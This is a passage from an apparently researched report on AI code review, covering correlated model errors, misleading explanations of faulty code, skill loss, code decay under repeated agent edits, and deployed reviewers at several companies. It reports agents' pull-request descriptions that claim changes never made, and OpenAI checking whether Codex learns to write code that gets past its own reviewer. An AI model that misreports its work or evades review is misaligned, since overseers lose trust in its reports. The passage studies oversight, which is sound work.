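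These results come from multiple-choice questions, and two models that choose the same wrong option might still miss different bugs. Evidence from code is more limited but suggests the same conclusion. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined programs that several models had written for the same problems. Programs that failed different tests often had the same underlying fault, so counting failed tests can make models look more different than they are. However, some faults occurred mostly in particular models' programs. On one problem, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that ran out of time, and the strongest models wrote none. A strong reviewer might catch that fault in a weak model's code, but this would again be because of its greater ability.

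Adding models doesn't help much if the final decision is a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) asked 15 models the same legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong mostly chose the same wrong answer, and they outvoted those that got it right.

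Different models are more useful as reviewers when somebody checks the evidence they supply than when their verdicts are counted. If one of 15 reviewers reports that a customer can open another customer's invoice and includes the request that does it, a developer can use that request to confirm the fault, even though the other 14 approved the code.

People may add more variety than another model does. *The Specification as Quality Gate* describes a 2025 study of software tests in which errors in AI-written checks clustered, while human errors were spread widely.

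## Experiments on explaining and extending AI-written code

An explanation, unlike a critique, leaves the reader to decide whether the code is sound. Developers ask agents for explanations far more often than for reviews. But researchers found that explanations did not, overall, help programmers tell correct assertions about code from faulty ones, and that vague explanations made people more confident. Building on code can expose a fault that an explanation hides, but it can also make the fault harder to find. In experiments where models repeatedly revised or extended their own code, the code got worse.

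### A fluent explanation of a faulty function

Suppose the shop wants to know when it has charged a customer twice. A developer asks an agent for a function that looks at one customer's payments for the day and returns True if any two are less than £1 apart. The agent writes:

```
def possible_double_charge(payments):
    return any(abs(a - b) < 1
               for a in payments for b in payments if a != b)
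```

Here `abs(a - b)` is the difference between two amounts, and `a != b` means they aren't equal. The developer asks what that last condition is for. The agent replies that the function compares each payment with all the others, and that the condition stops it from comparing a payment with itself, which would always match.

The explanation is plausible, because the function does need something to prevent that, but it is wrong. The condition compares amounts, so it skips every pair of equal payments. If the shop charges a customer £40 twice, the function returns False. The shop function is invented, but its mistake comes from an example that Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) use in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* to show how easily a reader can miss this type of fault.

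A test exposes the mistake only if it uses the right input. An agent that has misunderstood the condition might test payments of £40.00 and £40.50, for which the function correctly returns True.

Testing a prediction works better here. The developer assumes the explanation is correct, uses it to predict what the function should return for a case that matters, and then runs the function. According to the explanation, two payments of £40 should give True. The function returns False, so the explanation and the code can't both be right. The developer can do this without understanding the code, but they need to choose an input for which "the same payment" and "the same amount" mean different things.

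Trying to extend the code might also expose the mistake. If the shop decides to look only for exact duplicates, the agent might lower the limit from £1 to half a penny. The function will then never return True, and somebody will notice this the first time a customer complains about a double charge. But if the shop instead asks for a weekly email that counts suspected double charges, the email will work and the count will be reassuringly low, so staff will have less reason than before to look at the function.

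### Whether explanations help people judge code

Kaufman and colleagues gave 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, short functions to review. Each function came with an assertion, a line of code that states what must be true of the function's output and raises an error if it isn't. Language models had written the assertions, and about half were wrong. Most assertions had a comment explaining them in plain English, which could be exact, too strict, too vague or incorrect.

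Participants recognized 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. For a function very like the double-charge example, they recognized the incorrect assertion only 17.6% of the time.

The comments did not significantly improve accuracy, even when they described the assertion exactly. Participants were right 54.3% of the time with vague comments, which left out one of the assertion's conditions, and 62.7% of the time with no comment. Kaufman and colleagues treat that difference as anecdotal, but accuracy was significantly lower with vague comments than with exact ones. Vague comments raised average confidence from 3.99 with no comment to 4.25. An explanation that leaves something out can therefore make people more confident in a judgement without making it more accurate.

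Participants who caught a faulty assertion spent 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 seconds for those who wrongly accepted one. More experienced programmers were no more accurate.

In a follow-up, ten more programmers thought aloud as they judged assertions. In 18 of the 29 cases where they decided an assertion was wrong, they worked through an input that would break it. They mostly did this to confirm a suspicion they already had. People therefore tend to skip this check when nothing looks wrong, although it would expose the double-charge fault.

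Even an accurate explanation of code can fail to reveal what is missing. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed marketing and sales professionals explanations of data analyses that a model had programmed. The participants never saw the code, but the researchers had corrected the explanations to match it. They warned participants that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus to those who did best at finding them.

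The ten participants still missed serious flaws, including some that nobody found, and they overlooked missing steps more often than wrong ones. A reader could do the same with the invoice page. The description "It fetches the invoice with the requested number, converts it to a PDF and sends it" is accurate, but the reader has to notice that it doesn't mention checking who owns the invoice.

Presenting the explanation as a list of separate steps helped participants notice one of the simpler flaws. The model was supposed to estimate sales for prices between $800 and $1,200 but had done so only for $1,000. Five of ten participants noticed this when the explanation was ordinary prose, and eight of nine did when it was a list of steps. When each step also came with alternative methods, only four of nine noticed. These groups are very small, and the alternatives seemed to help with some other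 tasks.

An explanation attached to the relevant piece of code may be more useful than one in a separate chat. The *Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants for Code Comprehension* (2025) describes a tool called Ivie, which places short explanations beside newly generated code. Programmers using it answered 90.2% of questions about the code correctly, compared with 65.0% for those using a chatbot in their editor. This is good evidence that explanations can help people understand code, though people can understand what code does without noticing that it does the wrong thing.

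*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) reports an experiment in which 34 participants followed an AI reviewer's recommendation most often when it came with a moderate amount of explanation. The paper says that testing whether explanations help developers detect incorrect recommendations would require a different design, which pairs each amount of explanation with both correct and flawed recommendations. Without that comparison, more agreement with the AI could mean better judgement or more overreliance.

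### What people learn when a model writes the code

Explanations might also help in the longer run by teaching people enough to judge later code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized trial with 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at the same time. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, including a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions.

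Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI. The group that had used the assistant averaged 50% and the other group averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 of the quiz's 27 points, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The group with the assistant had not finished the coding work significantly faster.

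The gap between people with and without the assistant was largest on questions about finding bugs, the skill a reviewer most needs. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without the assistant learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. The median was three errors without the assistant and one with it.

The researchers also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted participants by how they had used the assistant:

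| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
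| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

People who asked for explanations along with their code, or afterwards, did at least as well as the average person without AI, while people who only delegated did far worse. Those who kept asking the assistant to find and fix problems, the habit closest to AI review, scored lowest.

The individual scores are weak evidence. The 86% comes from two people. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) also points out that participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked questions might have learned more anyway. Of the 25 recorded participants with the assistant, 21 asked for at least one explanation, yet the group still scored lower overall, so asking a question evidently isn't enough if the assistant then does the work.

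Still, other trials have had similar results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. These participants also chose how to use the assistant, so a trial that randomly assigned some people to ask for explanations and others to delegate would show much more clearly whether explanations cause the gains.

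*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested how well people understood code they had just produced, whereas Shen and Tamkin tested knowledge of a library. The 35 participants, who included students, academics and professional developers, wrote one short piece of Java by themselves and produced another with a chat assistant. The researchers then planted small faults in both, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and asked participants to find them. Participants did not know about this test in advance.

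On average, participants found 11% more of the faults in code they had written themselves and finished 20% faster. Those who relied heavily on the assistant and engaged little with the task understood the code significantly less well. The average difference is fairly modest, but each program was a single function, and participants who used a chat assistant still had to paste the code in and make it work. A coding agent removes that step. Oertel and colleagues describe a study by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built websites. Students who used a coding agent scored substantially lower on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot.

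### Whether explanations match the code

A false explanation can mislead even an attentive reader. *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (2026) cites an early evaluation in which the original Codex model's explanations were correct 67.2% of the time. The literature review that covers Ivie reports 95% accuracy for a later teaching tool called CodeAid, and Leith found 91.1% for Claude on a single project. These studies used different code and standards, so their results can't be compared directly to measure a rate of improvement, but explanations have probably become much more accurate.

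The description at the top of a pull request is often the only explanation a reviewer reads. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored 23,247 agent-authored pull requests from AIDev's popular projects on how well the description matched the change. They found a serious mismatch in 406 (1.7%), with rates ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for Copilot.

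Gong and colleagues then classified 432 partial or complete mismatches by hand. In 45.4% of these, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made, and in 22.0% it left out significant changes. Many of the mismatches were probably easy to spot. They advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some of these pull requests were unfinished. Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with serious mismatches, compared with 80.0% of the others.

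The 1.7% is weak evidence about subtler errors. The score depends on whether the description is about the right length for the change, mentions the types of file that changed, and uses language that suits the type of task. It missed nearly half of the mismatches in a sample the researchers had labelled by hand. For the invoice page, a description such as "lets customers securely download their own invoices" would probably score well.

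*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions are generally coherent with their edits, but it too measured similarity, which can miss a wrong explanation. For example, the wrong explanation of the double-charge function differs from the right one only in whether it says the code compares payments or amounts.

An explanation written as a program can be checked by running it. *AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) describes a system that produces property-based tests, which state a general rule and try it on many inputs. For the double-charge function, the rule might be that any list containing the same amount twice should give True, and the test would fail almost immediately. With GPT-5-mini, 51.6% of the system's first attempts at such tests were correct, and 73.4% of the final tests were correct after a refinement stage. A runnable explanation can therefore still be wrong, but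 a failing test gives the developer a specific input to investigate.

### How agents word their explanations

Explanations can also be true but hard to read. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) examined text that nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, wrote in casual chats, essays and 45 coding sessions. In each coding session, an agent searched a real GitHub project for bugs and fixed those it was confident about.

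Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the developer who owned the project. It was told to ask about particular findings, request plain explanations and question changes that looked risky. It saw only the agent's messages, not the code, the changes or the commands the agent ran, so the sessions resemble those of a developer who judges fixes entirely by what the agent writes about them.

Clark and colleagues counted features of language that earlier research had linked to slower or more difficult reading. These include three or more nouns in a row, long gaps between words that belong together, unusual word pairs, and lifeless subjects with verbs that normally describe living things, as in "is_file() swallows that and returns False". All nine models used this last feature more than human writers did. Most of the features became less common when the researchers translated the text into Japanese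 and back, which changes the wording but roughly keeps the meaning. This suggests the agents could have made much the same points in plainer language.

Clark and colleagues suspect that training is responsible, because it often rewards correct answers but not clear ones. To test part of this idea, they trained a small model to write sentences under a penalty for length. It came to prefer shorter wordings, sometimes even in constructions it had not practised. This shows that pressure to be brief can change a model's style, but not that it explains the style of the nine larger models. Claude Opus 5.5 had lower rates of the difficult features than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, so the style can also improve.

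The study measured wording, not understanding. No person had to decide whether a fix was sound, and nobody checked whether the agents' explanations were true. A simulated developer may also cope easily with sentences that would make a real one give up.

### How extending code tests it

Extending code puts it in situations its author may not have considered. Suppose the shop wants to let a company's accountant download invoices for all the company's staff. Whoever builds this has to decide whose invoices an accountant may see, and will naturally look for the rule that applies to ordinary customers. The invoice page has no such rule, so they discover that the check is missing.

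Suppose the code behind a shop's invoice page has a fault, and the shop asks an agent to add a button that emails an invoice. The agent reuses that code and the button works the first time, but now both features have the fault. Any later repair must keep both working. By then an agent may also have written tests that treat the faulty behaviour as correct. A successful extension is therefore good evidence only about the parts of the old code that it uses in a new way.

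In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) report an early experiment on repeated code revision by a model. They began with ten pieces of security-sensitive code in which neither scanning tools nor experts had found vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each piece ten times in a row under each of four types of request, producing 400 versions. Nobody corrected the code between rounds.

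| What each request asked for | Vulnerabilities found | Of these, critical |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 29 |
| Faster or more efficient code | 124 | 37 |
| General improvement | 67 | 14 |
| Better security | 38 | 7 |

Critical vulnerabilities increased by 37.6% after five rounds. The original code had no known vulnerabilities, so the increase must be relative to earlier revisions. Vulnerabilities of all severities rose from an average of 2.1 per piece of code in the first round to 6.2 in the last three.

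In one case, GPT-4o kept adding features to a function that checked whether a login was valid. It first added a cache of recent results that could leak information through response times. It later introduced a database weakness, and then a password recovery feature that disclosed private information. With each feature, the next round had more code to build on and more places where a fault could go unnoticed.

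GPT-4o is long out of date, and ten pieces of code are a small sample. The experiment also forced the model to change code that needed no changes, much like the reviewers in the previous section that broke working programs. Shukla and colleagues sensibly recommend that people check the code between rounds, but they didn't test this, because no version of the experiment included a human reviewer.

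### Agents that keep extending their own code

Newer benchmarks give agents a better reason to change the code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 programming problems, split into 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for other languages, then for more complicated search patterns. An agent that writes its first version around Python alone will have to redo much of it later.

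At each stage, the agent receives the new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation or the tests. This resembles a developer opening a fresh session and asking for one more feature.

None of the 15 models solved any problem from start to finish. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test in 14.8% of stages. This is a strict standard because each stage repeats the tests from earlier ones, so one old mistake can make every later stage fail. Counting only the tests for new requirements, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of stages. Across the models, agents got the central new features right in 64.6% of stages at the start of a problem and 35.5% at the end, while the cost per stage more than doubled.

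Orlanski and colleagues also measured how tangled the code became. They gave each function a weight based on its number of lines and its complexity, which roughly counts the different paths that a program can take through it:

weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with complexity 20, and four functions of 25 lines with complexity 5. The large function weighs 20 × √100 = 200 and the small ones weigh 5 × √25 = 25 each, so erosion is 200 / 300, or 67%. If the agent adds its next feature to the large function, and that function grows to 144 lines with complexity 25, its weight rises to 300 and erosion rises to 75%. A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or long-winded.

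For comparison, the researchers measured 473 Python projects on GitHub:

| | Agents' code | GitHub projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 68% | 34% |
| Average verbosity | 44% | 19% |
| Share in which erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |

In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a single function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, mostly by adding nearly identical code for each new option. Such code matters for oversight as well as maintenance, because developers in the experiment by Singh and colleagues described earlier accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

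The comparison with GitHub projects is rough because those projects differ from the benchmark's problems in size, age and purpose. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the agents' declining success comes from their own bad code. Later requirements may be harder, and the experiment has no condition in which an agent starts a late stage from well-organized code. Orlanski and colleagues cite a similar decline in EvoClaw, a benchmark based on the histories of real projects, where pass rates fell from 80% to 38% as agents built on their own changes.

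Instructions improved the code's starting quality but did little to slow its decline. When Orlanski and colleagues told three GPT models to avoid specific bad habits, erosion fell by 34% to 58% and verbosity by roughly 30%. The code still tended to deteriorate at about the same rate, although GPT-5.4's rate improved. The cleaner code was not more correct, as the share of stages that passed every test fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

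Newer models would probably do better on these problems. But each agent in the benchmark extended only its own code, and no person or AI reviewer examined the work between stages. The benchmark therefore didn't test whether a different model would have noticed the code becoming tangled, or whether a review at each stage would have stopped it.

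## Deployed AI reviewers: what happens to their comments

Developers act on between a sixth and a half of AI reviewers' comments, depending on the product and how researchers count. OpenAI found that authors changed the code after 46% of its reviewer's comments on pull requests written by Codex and 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people. These figures show that AI reviewers influence real code, but not that their comments were right. Companies have published very little about the defects their reviewers miss.

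### OpenAI's rule for when to comment

OpenAI trained a code reviewer into two of its Codex models, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In a December 2025 post with the same title as her talk, Trębacz and her colleagues express her rule for when a comment is worth making as a formula:

value of a comment = P(correct) × harm prevented − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

P(correct) and P(incorrect) are the chances that the comment is right or wrong. The harm prevented is the damage the defect would have done if nobody had caught it. Whether the comment is right or wrong, the developer bears the cost of checking it. The cost of a false alarm is any damage beyond that, such as the time someone spends changing code that already worked.

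Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reviewer is 70% sure that a page will crash when a customer's basket is empty. Tracking down the crash later would take 120 minutes, checking the comment takes 10, and a false alarm would waste another 30. The comment is worth 0.7 × 120 − 10 − 0.3 × 30, or 65 minutes, so the reviewer should make it. Now suppose the reviewer is certain it has found a spelling mistake in a note to other programmers. Correcting it takes two minutes and saves a future reader one, so the comment is worth −1 minute even though it is right.

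The formula also gives the lowest probability at which a comment is worth making:

P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (harm prevented + cost of a false alarm)

For the crash, the threshold is 40 / 150, or about 27%. If showing customers strangers' invoices would harm the shop as much as losing 5,000 minutes, the threshold for reporting that fault is below 1%. Under this rule, even a faint suspicion of a serious fault is worth reporting, as long as someone can check it quickly.

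OpenAI nevertheless favoured precision over recall, because developers stop using a tool that is slow or noisy. Trębacz and her colleagues say they accepted modestly lower recall in exchange for developers' trust. Each false alarm makes developers less likely to read the next comment, and the formula accounts for this only if its false-alarm term includes that effect. A project can change the balance between precision and recall through its own instructions to the reviewer.

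The choice makes sense for a product, because a reviewer can't find defects once developers have switched it off. But developers notice false alarms and usually don't notice missed defects, so their complaints will push a company towards precision even where the formula would favour recall.

### Why the reviewer needs the whole codebase

Like CriticGPT, many early AI reviewers could not search a project's files. They received only the diff and perhaps a few surrounding lines, which made reviews fast but hid how a change affected the rest of the code.

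OpenAI had experienced engineers judge AI review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Given only the diff, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. It caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the repository and run code. Training the model specifically for review improved its comments further.

The engineers' judgements are uncertain. Trębacz said in her talk that even they found it very hard to tell whether a comment was correct when they didn't maintain the code. This weakens the idea that people can easily check a critique. A developer who owns the code can judge better, but as agents write more of it, fewer developers will know their own projects that well.

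### Why the training checker is a different tool

OpenAI also uses automatic checks to score the code its models write during training. Checking code for training and checking it for customers have opposite priorities, which is a reason not to use the same checker for both.

In training, a false alarm wastes nobody's time, while a missed error may teach the model that the error is acceptable, so the checker should catch as much as it can. It can also have extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to guess what the code is supposed to do. But the shipped reviewer often has to work from an incomplete request and unwritten conventions, and comments that assume a particular intent will often be wrong.

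Trębacz and her colleagues warn that a single checker could fail at both jobs. A model that learns too well how to satisfy its checker may become overcautious or formulaic and frustrate its users. OpenAI therefore treats training the reviewer as a separate task, although the same underlying model writes and reviews the code.

### Does the reviewer work as well on Codex's own code?

By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, as well as every pull request inside the company. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by the cloud version of Codex. OpenAI doesn't give the figure for human-written pull requests, so the 36% doesn't show whether Codex's code had more or fewer problems than human-written code.

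Authors changed the code in response to 52.7% of all the reviewer's comments. The rate for human-written pull requests was almost the same, at 53%, so if both figures cover the same comments, only a small minority of the comments can have been on Codex's own pull requests. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to how well AI reviews AI-written code.

Trębacz and her colleagues monitor whether Codex learns to write code that gets past its own review. They cannot measure this directly, so they compare how often the reviewer raises problems worth acting on in Codex's code and in human-written code. They conclude that the reviewer "remains similarly effective, suggesting that oversight is not being meaningfully weakened".

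The share of comments that lead to a change only weakly supports this conclusion, because it leaves out the defects the reviewer missed. Suppose Codex's code and people's code each contain 100 defects, and the reviewer reports 30 of Codex's and 60 of people's. If authors fix half of the reported defects in each case, the share is 50% for both, although the reviewer missed 70 defects in Codex's code and 40 in people's.

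OpenAI's own test of recall suggests the opposite. The test used problems in the company's codebase that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. GPT-5.1-Codex found a large share of the serious ones with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, which supports the theory that finding flaws can be easier than avoiding them. But recall was consistently lower on Codex-written code than on human-written code, and it fell faster when OpenAI gave the reviewer less time to think.

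The true gap could be larger. If successive OpenAI models all overlook a certain type of defect, the earlier reviewer would have missed it too, so it would never have entered the test. But the defects in Codex's code may have been harder for any reviewer to find. Having another company's model review both sets of code would help distinguish these explanations.

OpenAI therefore has good evidence that its reviewer was useful on Codex's code, but its results suggest that the reviewer was less effective there than on people's code. OpenAI would also need to repeat the recall test as its models improve to show that oversight wasn't weakening, and the post reports the test for only one model. The models in the post are now old, so the gap between the reviewer's effectiveness on Codex's code and on people's code may since have closed or widened.

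### What a code change proves

An author who changes the code after a comment may not have judged the comment to be right. A person may have checked it and agreed, or may have found it quicker to comply than to argue. A coding agent may comply with almost any comment. On Lopopolo's team, agents keep revising until every AI reviewer approves, so most comments will lead to a change whether or not they are right.

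OpenAI says authors often made their changes with Codex's help. In those cases, the same model may have written the code, criticized it and changed it, while the author may have only passed on the comment. When Codex reviewed Claude's competition programs, it broke 13 that had worked, and a company that measures success by counting code changes would have recorded each of those as a success.

A code change may also fail to fix the problem. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject any quantity of zero or less but accepts −3. A developer first reformats the line, which doesn't change what the function accepts. The next version rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. A later version moves the check into a separate function and correctly rejects zero as well, but a subsequent edit to that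 separate function allows zero again.

A tool that treats any change to the line as a fix would close the comment after the reformatting. Alenezi tested such a rule on 441 invented histories of this kind, based on 12 small programs. When a later version still had the problem, the rule marked it as fixed 72.9% of the time. Alenezi chose how many histories contained cosmetic edits and partial repairs, so this isn't an estimate of how often the rule fails in real projects.

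Running tests worked much better. An AI system that saw only the comment and the original code wrote three tests for each problem, and Alenezi's program reran them whenever the relevant code changed. This reduced the 72.9% figure to 13% and caught 88.3% of the repaired problems that came back. Running only the reviewer's own example was less reliable, because a partial repair could pass it.

A comment that leads to no change may still be correct. The developer may have postponed the repair, fixed the problem elsewhere or wrongly dismissed the comment, as Trębacz did before she spent an hour investigating.

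### How often developers accept AI comments

Zhong and colleagues also compared how developers respond to suggestions from AI reviewers and from people, looking at comments that include replacement code a developer can apply directly. They counted a suggestion as adopted if a later change to the same line moved the code closer to the suggested code and remained until the pull request was merged.

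Developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 AI suggestions and 56.5% of the 25,673 human ones. The adopted totals were nearly equal, at about 14,600 AI suggestions and 14,500 human ones, but developers didn't adopt about 73,400 AI suggestions, compared with 11,200 human ones.

Some of those unadopted suggestions were still useful. Zhong and colleagues read a sample of 383 that had received a reply. In 24.0% of cases, the developer had fixed the problem in a different way. Of the rest, 28.7% of the sample were incorrect, and 16.4% proposed a change that was unnecessary or that somebody had already made.

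The study also shows how often each pairing of reviewer and author led directly to a related change, without further discussion between people and agents:

| Reviewer and author | Conversations | Led directly to a related change |
|---|---|---|
| Person reviewing a person's code | 116,874 | 47.6% |
| Person reviewing an agent's code | 6,519 | 17.5% |
| AI reviewing a person's code | 154,469 | 24.5% |
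| AI reviewing an agent's code | 928 | 30.9% |

The figure for people reviewing agents' code, 17.5%, is low partly because of how agents respond. In two-thirds of those conversations, the agent replied and the discussion continued, and the figure doesn't count any change made later.

AI comments on agents' code led to changes slightly more often than AI comments on people's code, but OpenAI found the opposite. Neither result is strong evidence about the quality of the comments. In nearly all of the 928 conversations, an agent was reviewing code written by the same product, which may have been more likely than a person to make the suggested changes.

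People also use reviews to ask questions. Questions made up 31% of human reviewers' opening comments on people's code and 17% of their opening comments on agents' code, while more than 95% of AI comments suggested an improvement or reported a defect. An AI reviewer that asked how far back "past invoices" should go might help the shop more than one that suggested a tidier way to fetch them.

The 56.3% rejection rate from Lin and colleagues' study of CodeRabbit, given in the section on public repositories, covers only comments that received a reply. Developers replied to 31,073 of 332,693 comments, or about 9%. They accepted 36.4% of the comments they replied to, and another 7.3% started a discussion between people. The replies probably over-represent disagreement, because developers may reply to explain why they disagree but just fix the code when they agree. Developers may also have ignored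 many of the comments they didn't reply to.

The labels may also overstate how often developers rejected comments. Lin and colleagues had GPT-5.1 sort the replies and told it to count a reply as a rejection unless the developer accepted the comment or called in another person. A developer who only asked CodeRabbit what a comment meant could therefore be counted as rejecting it.

Developers said the reported problem wasn't real in 43.3% of the rejected comments. For example, CodeRabbit warned that a page might keep requesting more data forever, and the developer explained that the server controls when to stop. In 23.7% of the rejected comments, the developer had deliberately chosen an imperfect solution, such as leaving out error handling in a prototype. The share of comments that developers accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025.

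*RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers at Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking tool Jira, changed the code after 38.7% of the AI reviewer's comments and 44.45% of human comments. The figures come from less than a week in July 2025, and the AI reviewer ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model than those in use now.

These studies count different things, so their results don't rank the products:

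| Source | What counted as success | AI comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trębacz | The author changed the code | 46% on Codex's code, 53% on people's | Not reported |
| Tantithamthavorn and colleagues | The lines under the comment changed in the next commit | 38.7% | 44.45% |
| Lin and colleagues | The developer replied and accepted the comment | 36.4% of comments with replies | Not reported |
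| Zhong and colleagues | The suggested code was adopted and merged | 16.6% | 56.5% |

Comparing AI reviewers' comments with people's is useful, since a large share of people's comments don't lead to a change either. At Atlassian, AI reviewers did almost as well as people, but in the projects in Zhong's study they did much worse. The study's stricter definition of success can't fully explain the difference, because people did better under it. Atlassian's filtering of weak comments may explain part of it.

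### When a company trains on its own success measure

Atlassian's system discards many comments before anyone sees them. One model removes comments that don't match the code, and a smaller model then removes those that seem unlikely to lead to a change. Atlassian trained the smaller model on more than 50,000 past comments, each labeled by whether developers had resolved it.

This filter learns which comments developers act on, and those aren't always the most important ones. It probably removes a lot of vague remarks, but it might also keep an easy suggestion about a variable name and discard a correct warning that would take a week to address. The 38.7% therefore partly measures how well the filter predicts developers' behaviour.

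*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) gives some support for this concern. It found that the best predictor of whether developers resolved an AI comment was whether the comment included ready-made code, and that developers were less likely to act on long and complex comments. A fault in a system's design may need a long explanation and have no fix that fits in a comment.

Trębacz warned of the same risk in her talk, saying OpenAI could give too much weight to what it can measure. She also said developers' responses could provide training signals for recursive reward modelling. An assistant that learns mainly from whether people act on its comments may become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

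### Whether people review less

After Atlassian introduced its AI reviewer, people wrote fewer comments. Pull requests with AI comments averaged 2.87 human comments, 35.6% fewer than the 4.45 on those without. They also went through in a median of 14 hours, compared with 21 hours for those without. Pull requests that receive AI comments may differ from others, but Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also found that both measures fell across the company's repositories after the launch.

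They describe the drop in human comments as a reduction in reviewers' workload, but people may also have looked less carefully, as Bodkin and colleagues suspect of a similar drop in AI projects. In a separate test on past pull requests, only 7% had an AI comment that matched a human one in both place and meaning, so the AI seems unlikely to have made most of the missing human comments first.

Some developers share this concern. One challenge listed in the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) is the worry that, after relying on AI, they haven't reviewed a change closely enough themselves.

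Anthropic reports that 54% of its pull requests now get substantive review comments, up from 16% before it introduced its AI reviewer. The 54% appears to include the AI's own comments, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic's engineers review more or less than they used to. The AI reviewer finds something in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and in 31% of those with fewer than 50.

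In one case, the AI reviewer flagged a one-line change that would have stopped people from logging in to a service. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught the problem alone, but could confirm it once the reviewer had pointed it out. This is the kind of help that scalable oversight is meant to provide, although companies tend to publish their best examples.

### Few complaints don't prove high precision

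Anthropic also says that its engineers mark fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. The true share of incorrect findings could be higher, because an engineer who sees a false alarm may just ignore it. Atlassian put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on its reviewer's comments and found that engineers rarely clicked either. OpenAI reports that over 80% of reactions to its reviewer's comments are positive, but this figure also leaves out comments that nobody reacted to.

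*Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a system that sends each proposed change to as many as seven specialized AI reviewers. They cover subjects such as security, performance and documentation. Another model combines their findings, drops weak ones and decides whether to approve or block the change. Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system carried out 131,246 reviews of 48,095 proposed changes, at an average cost of $1.19 per review.

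The system produced 159,103 findings, or about 1.2 per review. Cloudflare kept this number low by telling each reviewer what to ignore. The security reviewer, for example, must leave out theoretical risks that would need unlikely conditions. Cloudflare found these instructions more valuable than telling the reviewers what to look for.

Engineers at Cloudflare can override its review system by writing "break glass" in a comment. They did this 288 times, on 0.6% of changes, which is the figure Cloudflare says it is proudest of. But most changes never needed an override, because the system approves a change unless it finds something serious. The share of blocked changes that were overridden would be more informative, but Cloudflare doesn't say how many changes were blocked. Developers can also take the easier step of replying "won't fix" to a finding, which the system then treats as resolved.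 Cloudflare doesn't say how many findings led to a repair.

An AI reviewer's approvals deserve as much attention as its complaints, because an approval may lead a person to look less closely at the code. It can also approve code after describing what is wrong with it. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude's Haiku model accepted 28 wrong changes at one setting, and it named the defect in 16 of those reviews.

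Cloudflare says its AI reviewers struggle to judge whether a change fits a system's overall design, whether it will break other systems that depend on it, and whether it contains faults that appear only with unusual timing. People therefore still have to check for these problems themselves, and they won't see from a list of the AI's findings that these checks are still needed.

### Defects that get through

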